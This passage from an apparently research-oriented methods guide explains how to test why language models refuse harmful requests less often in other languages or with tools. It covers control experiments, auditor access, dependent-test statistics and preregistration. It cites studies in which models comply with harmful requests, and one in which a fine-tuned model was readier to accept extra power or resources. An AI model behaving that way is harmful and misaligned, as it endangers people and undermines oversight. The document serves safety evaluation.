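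On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On most chat tests, however, the copies trained on good and bad documents scored about the same, and at least as high as the copy trained on neither. On agent tasks, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly. Since bad documents helped in chat about as much as good ones, the topic itself may have made the difference, as OpenAI suggests. Without the copy trained on bad documents, the improvement in chat might have looked like evidence that good examples teach good behaviour.

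The two midtraining studies may be compatible. OpenAI did no safety training after training on the documents, in order to isolate their effect. Li and colleagues followed the documents with demonstrations of good behaviour, and found that the two stages together worked much better than either alone. Documents may therefore help mainly by shaping what a model learns from later safety training. This is only a plausible guess, because the studies also used different documents, models and tests.

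### From a working repair to a cause

The main objection to all these experiments is that a successful repair proves its absence caused the failure in only one sense, which is that the failure would have been smaller if the developers had included the repair. This is true of every repair that works, and several may work on the same gap.

The recovery arm is inherently prone to a similar problem because it can close most of a gap while harmful openings stay as common as before, as in the earlier example with tools. The experimenter should therefore record how often answers in each setting open harmfully and how often they end up harmful.

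The best published control for part of the objection comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. They trained two models with the same amount of computation, but for one they replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. That model scored higher on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit, and its average over all 53 was 9.1 points higher. When the replacement data came only from health conversations, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health.

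To test whether any training on these difficult conversations would have helped, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. It didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model with the original reward improved on seven. The improvement therefore depended on what was rewarded, not just on the conversations used.

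The models weren't matched on ability or caution, though. The improved model scored 4.7 points higher on a test of graduate-level science and 7.1 points higher on software engineering, so some of its better behaviour could come from greater competence. It also refused more often, at 23.9% compared with 13.2% on the alignment tests, and 2.7% compared with 1.5% in everyday chat. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only prompts that neither model refused. The suite included AgentHarm, which tests harmful requests, but most of the 53 tests concerned other behaviour, so the overall gain doesn't show that refusal transferred better.

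A study of refusal would need several controls of this kind, each for a different doubt:

| Doubt | Control | Result that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Any extra safety training would help | More ordinary English refusals and harmless answers | The repair closes more of the gap than the control |
| Seeing the prompts is enough | The same prompts, with answers or rewards that don't teach the repair | The gap stays |
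| The repair works whatever the cause | The other two repairs, with equal data | They do much less in the same setting |
| The missing ingredient didn't create the gap | Full safety training, and the same training without that ingredient | The gap appears only when the ingredient is missing |

The last control answers the objection most directly because it creates the failure instead of repairing it. It has to start from a model that can follow instructions but has had no safety training. Suppose the full recipe includes 12 languages and gives refusal rates of 95% in English and 85% in Yoruba, which is not one of the 12. If replacing the other 11 languages with more English lowers the Yoruba rate to 45% and leaves English at 95%, narrow coverage was enough to widen the gap from 10 points to 50. RefusEU's comparison between English-only and balanced training has roughly this form, but it used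 unequal data, tested languages that were in the balanced mix, and started from a model that had already learned to refuse once.

Each repair should also correct the fault proposed in its explanation. After recovery training, the model should be harder to push into completing a harmful answer, and its divergence from the base model should extend further into harmful text. After cue training, alarming words should matter less in the English two-by-two test. If the Yoruba gap closes while these measurements stay the same, the repair worked in some other way. For the range arm, the harm probe and the refusal threshold can show whether training made harm easier to detect in Yoruba or lowered the amount of harm needed for refusal. Aziz and colleagues closed part of the language gap by recalibrating activations without training, so a little range training might do the same. Running the range arm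 at several sizes, say 50, 500 and 5,000 examples, would show how much of its effect appears with very little data. For that part of the effect, the model probably recognised the harm already.

Even a clean result applies first to the training recipe that the experimenter used. It shows that narrow coverage, shallow training or surface cues can produce a gap of a certain size, but a commercial model with undisclosed training data may have the same gap for a different reason. To test for a shared cause, the experimenter can run the earlier tests on both models. If they have the same divergence profile, cue effects and shift in refusal threshold, a shared cause becomes more likely. If the commercial model is closed, the experimenter can run only the tests that use prompts and answers, so the comparison will be less conclusive.

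## Combining the tests in one study

A full study can run the tests from least to most expensive, starting with those that need only prompts and answers. Later tests can then use earlier results. Researchers can train a harm probe on requests from the two-by-two test, use the graded steps to choose which part of the setting to examine inside the model, and use the internal measurements to help identify which training arms are worth running.

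### What each step rules out, and the access it needs

| Step | What it can rule out | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Behavioural checks | Lost ability, bad translation, chance, judge errors | Prompts and answers |
| 2. Varying wording and harm separately | Surface cues in the wording | Prompts and answers (usually weights for removing the chat template) |
| 3. Graded shifts | Parts of the setting that make no difference | Prompts and answers |
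| 4. Internal measurements | One version of mismatched generalisation, or token-shallow alignment | Weights, plus the base model's weights for divergence |
| 5. Training arms | Repairs that leave the gap open | Fine-tuning, plus the safety data and an earlier version of the model for leaving out an ingredient |

If the gap disappears in the first step, the study is over.

Black-box access gives auditors only prompts and answers. White-box access adds weights and activations, and outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation and custom fine-tuning. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators of the leading companies' models often get only black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that no outside evaluator has yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

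With black-box access, an experimenter can therefore complete the first three steps but can't separate the recognition version from the action version. If the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, they can also run the range and cue arms. The recovery arm also needs a custom training loss. Open weights allow all three repairs. However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that access to weights typically doesn't include the training data, so removing one ingredient from the original safety training requires the developer's help or a fully open training recipe.

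Tests of a closed model may also measure the software around it. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, tested five closed models through GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, which adds its own system prompt, tools and possibly filters. For 22 prompts, the product returned nothing in three attempts, and Bugaud counted these as refusals. A filter that works only in English would create a language gap unrelated to the model's safety training. Bugaud argues that the bare model would comply at least as often, but this isn't certain, because the product's tools could also weaken refusal, as tools did in Rodríguez and colleagues' study.

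All the steps should use the same reasoning setting. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model was 30 points less likely than a copy trained on good advice to decline extra power or resources, but with reasoning on, the two were about equally likely to decline. The model's internal readings, taken with reasoning off, had also shifted. Internal measurements taken without reasoning may therefore fail to explain answers given with reasoning.

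### A worked diagnosis

Suppose an open model refuses 90% of harmful requests in chat and 50% when it has tools. Each of the four explanations starts with a probability of 25%. After each result, the experimenter multiplies each explanation's probability by how likely that result would be if the explanation were true, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. *Clinical Predictive Modeling of Heart Failure* describes the same procedure for diagnosing patients, in which the updated probability after one test becomes the starting point for the next.

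The invented study finds that:

1. The model is still able to do harmless tasks with tools, and the fall in refusal is much larger than the change between two chat runs.
2. Removing alarming words in chat barely lowers refusal.
3. Most of the fall occurs when the tool list appears, while the user is still asking for prose.
4. A harm probe trained on chat separates harmful from harmless requests among those the model answered with tools.
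5. At equal scores on that probe, the model refuses less with tools than in chat.
6. Training on 50 examples with tools closes most of the gap, even for tools left out of the training.

Each cell gives the assumed probability of the result, then the explanation's updated share.

| Result | Recognition version | Action version | Token-shallow alignment | Surface-cue triggering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
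| 1. Real gap | 0.95 → 25% | 0.95 → 25% | 0.95 → 25% | 0.95 → 25% |
| 2. Small cue effect | 0.8 → 32% | 0.8 → 32% | 0.8 → 32% | 0.1 → 4% |
| 3. Early drop | 0.6 → 42% | 0.6 → 42% | 0.2 → 14% | 0.3 → 3% |
| 4. Harm readable | 0.2 → 15% | 0.8 → 62% | 0.8 → 21% | 0.5 → 2% |
| 5. Less refusal at equal scores | 0.2 → 4% | 0.8 → 70% | 0.8 → 23% | 0.5 → 2% |
| 6. Quick repair | 0.2 → 1% | 0.7 → 82% | 0.4 → 16% | 0.4 → 1% |

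The probabilities are judgements based on the earlier prediction table. None is 0 or 1, because any test can mislead. For example, the 0.2 for the recognition version in the fourth row allows for the possibility that the probe has learned topic or phrasing instead of harm.

### When tests share a probe or prompts

The final 82% is too confident, because results 4 and 5 come from the same probe. If the probe reads topic, both results could appear even though the model doesn't recognise the harm. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent counts much of the same evidence twice. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* explains that this multiplication is wrong for dependent tests, and uses the chain rule instead:

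P(4 and 5 | explanation) = P(4 | explanation) × P(5 | explanation and 4).

Suppose that, given result 4, result 5 has a probability of 0.8 under the recognition version and surface-cue triggering, and 0.9 under the other two. Result 5 then barely changes the probabilities. After the training result, the action version has a probability of 79% and the recognition version 5%. The odds favouring the action version over the recognition version are therefore about 16 to 1, compared with 56 to 1 before the correction.

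This kind of dependence can be large. In *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, a study of a bacterial infection, 69 patients tested positive on all five tests, while a model that assumed independence predicted 49.

Shared prompts cause a similar problem. If the requests without alarming words contain another cue that nobody noticed, the model might refuse them because of that cue, and a probe trained on the same requests could learn it too. Raising the probability of result 4 under surface-cue triggering from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts that explanation's final share only from about 2% to 3%. But the hidden cue also makes result 2 weaker evidence. Raising the probability of result 2 under the same explanation from 0.1 to 0.4 brings the final share to 10%.

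The best protection against dependence between the two tests is to use new requests and a separately trained probe for the second. An experimenter can also estimate the dependence by running both tests on models trained to have a known fault. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* measures dependence as the rate at which two tests are both correct, minus the product of their separate accuracies.

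### Several causes in one model

The calculation above assumes that one explanation accounts for the whole gap. If several causes contribute, a share of 79% for the action version doesn't mean that it explains 79% of the failures. Measuring how many failures it explains requires a separate analysis of individual requests.

Suppose a model with tools fails to refuse 120 harmful requests, 60 about weapons and 60 about fraud. Patching in the harm score from chat restores refusal for 54 of the weapons requests and 6 of the fraud requests. The pooled rate is 50% (95% interval about 41% to 59%), which looks like an even mixture, but the rate is 90% for weapons (80% to 95%) and 10% for fraud (5% to 20%). Most weapons failures begin at or before the step that registers harm, while most fraud failures begin later, so one repair is unlikely to fix both.

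Real averages can hide differences this large. In Bugaud's tests, Gemma 3 27B complied with 44% of harmful requests overall, but with 8% of those about human trafficking and 93% of those about surveillance. The mix of causes can also differ between models, as it did in the study by Aziz and colleagues.

Some of the restored refusals may be due to chance, so the experimenter should rerun the same requests without the patch and subtract the refusals that return anyway, as with the baseline for conditioned divergence.

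Assigning each failure to its most probable cause can also distort the estimated share of failures due to each cause. Suppose 60 failures each have a 60% chance of being action failures, and another 40 each have a 10% chance. Assigning them this way gives 60% action failures, but adding up the probabilities gives 36 + 4, or 40%. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate causes of death from interviews with caregivers. *Probabilistic Cause-of-death Assignment using Verbal Autopsies* (2014) criticises an earlier method for giving a near-guess the same weight as a near-certain assignment.

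An interval for these shares should include the uncertainty from sampling requests and from assigning causes. The experimenter can draw requests at random with replacement, draw a cause for each failure from its probabilities, recalculate the shares, and repeat this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. If the assignments depend on a disputed judgement, it also helps to report the shares with all disputed cases assigned one way and then the other, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) does in a catalogue of failures by AI agents.

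### How many requests a test needs

Many of these tests give the same request to a model under two conditions and record whether it refuses. The standard method for such pairs is McNemar's test, which uses only the requests whose outcome differs between conditions. If b requests are refused only in the first condition and c only in the second, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

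To plan the test, let d be the expected share of requests whose outcome differs and δ the difference in refusal rates that the test should detect. The formula in Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, then becomes

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²,

where 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Suppose removing a cue should lower refusal from 95% to 85%, with 11% of requests refused only with the cue and 1% only without it. Then d is 0.12, δ is 0.10, and N is 7.85 × 0.11 / 0.01, or 87 requests. Using different requests in the two conditions would take about 138 in each. (Kotawala warns that a common shortcut, adjusting the output of a calculator for unpaired data, can give half the required number.)

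With 87 requests, only about ten pairs would differ, so the version of the test matters. If b is 9 and c is 2, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.065. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, which gives 0.039. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake recommend the mid-p version in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013). Its error rate never exceeded the nominal 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined, while the exact version was much too conservative. The experimenter should choose a version before seeing the data.

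Paraphrases don't count as separate requests. If each request has m variants whose results have a correlation of r, the effective number of prompts is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. Thirty requests with six paraphrases each give 180 prompts, but with a correlation of 0.5 the effective number is only about 51. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that, on a maths test that puts each question into several languages, accounting for the correlation between translations of the same question nearly doubled the standard error.

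The simplest remedy is to resample whole requests, along with all their paraphrases, translations and repeated answers, as Kaplan does. This needs a reasonable number of requests. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items with 84 answers each. For one effect on harmful compliance, the p-value rose from 0.025 in the ordinary test to 0.18, because compliance barely varied in a few resamples. The paper kept 0.025 as its main result, but with 20 items neither figure is very reliable.

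A study that finds no difference should report the smallest difference its test could reliably detect. For example, a test using Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points, so finding no change would not rule out a substantial one.

### Predictions written down before the data

Researchers who have seen the results can easily choose probabilities that favour one explanation. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) defines preregistration as specifying in advance what a study will do and what the researchers expect to find. Here that includes the table of assumed probabilities, the rules for dropping requests, the topics to analyse separately, and the result that would count against each explanation.

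Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) set a useful example in *Qistas*, their plan for testing whether chatbots refuse some social groups more than others. They calculated that 30 pairs would detect only very large differences, so they raised the number to 50 before testing any model. They count a hypothesis as supported only if the test is significant in two complete runs after correcting for the number of tests. They also promise to publish every departure from the plan with its date, reason and effect.

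Preregistration can allow for corrections. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) disclosed and corrected an error in its registered estimates that was found after the outcomes were known, even though the correction strengthened the baseline. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a study of refusal mechanisms, fixed its decision thresholds in advance and described the null result as the more publishable one, which leaves less reason to search for a positive result.

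### A checklist for judging a claimed cause

- Could the model do harmless tasks in the target setting, and did the fall in refusal exceed the change between two source runs?
- What would each rival explanation have predicted for the same tests?
- Did harm vary independently of wording, both in the test requests and in the data used to train any probe?
- Did changing the proposed cause restore refusal of harmful requests without also raising refusal of harmless ones?
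- Do the main results depend on the same prompts, probe or judge?
- Are there separate results by topic, with intervals based on whole requests?
- If a test found no effect, how large an effect could it have missed?
- Did the researchers record their predictions before they saw the data?
- Does the claim go beyond the model, setting and reasoning mode that they tested?
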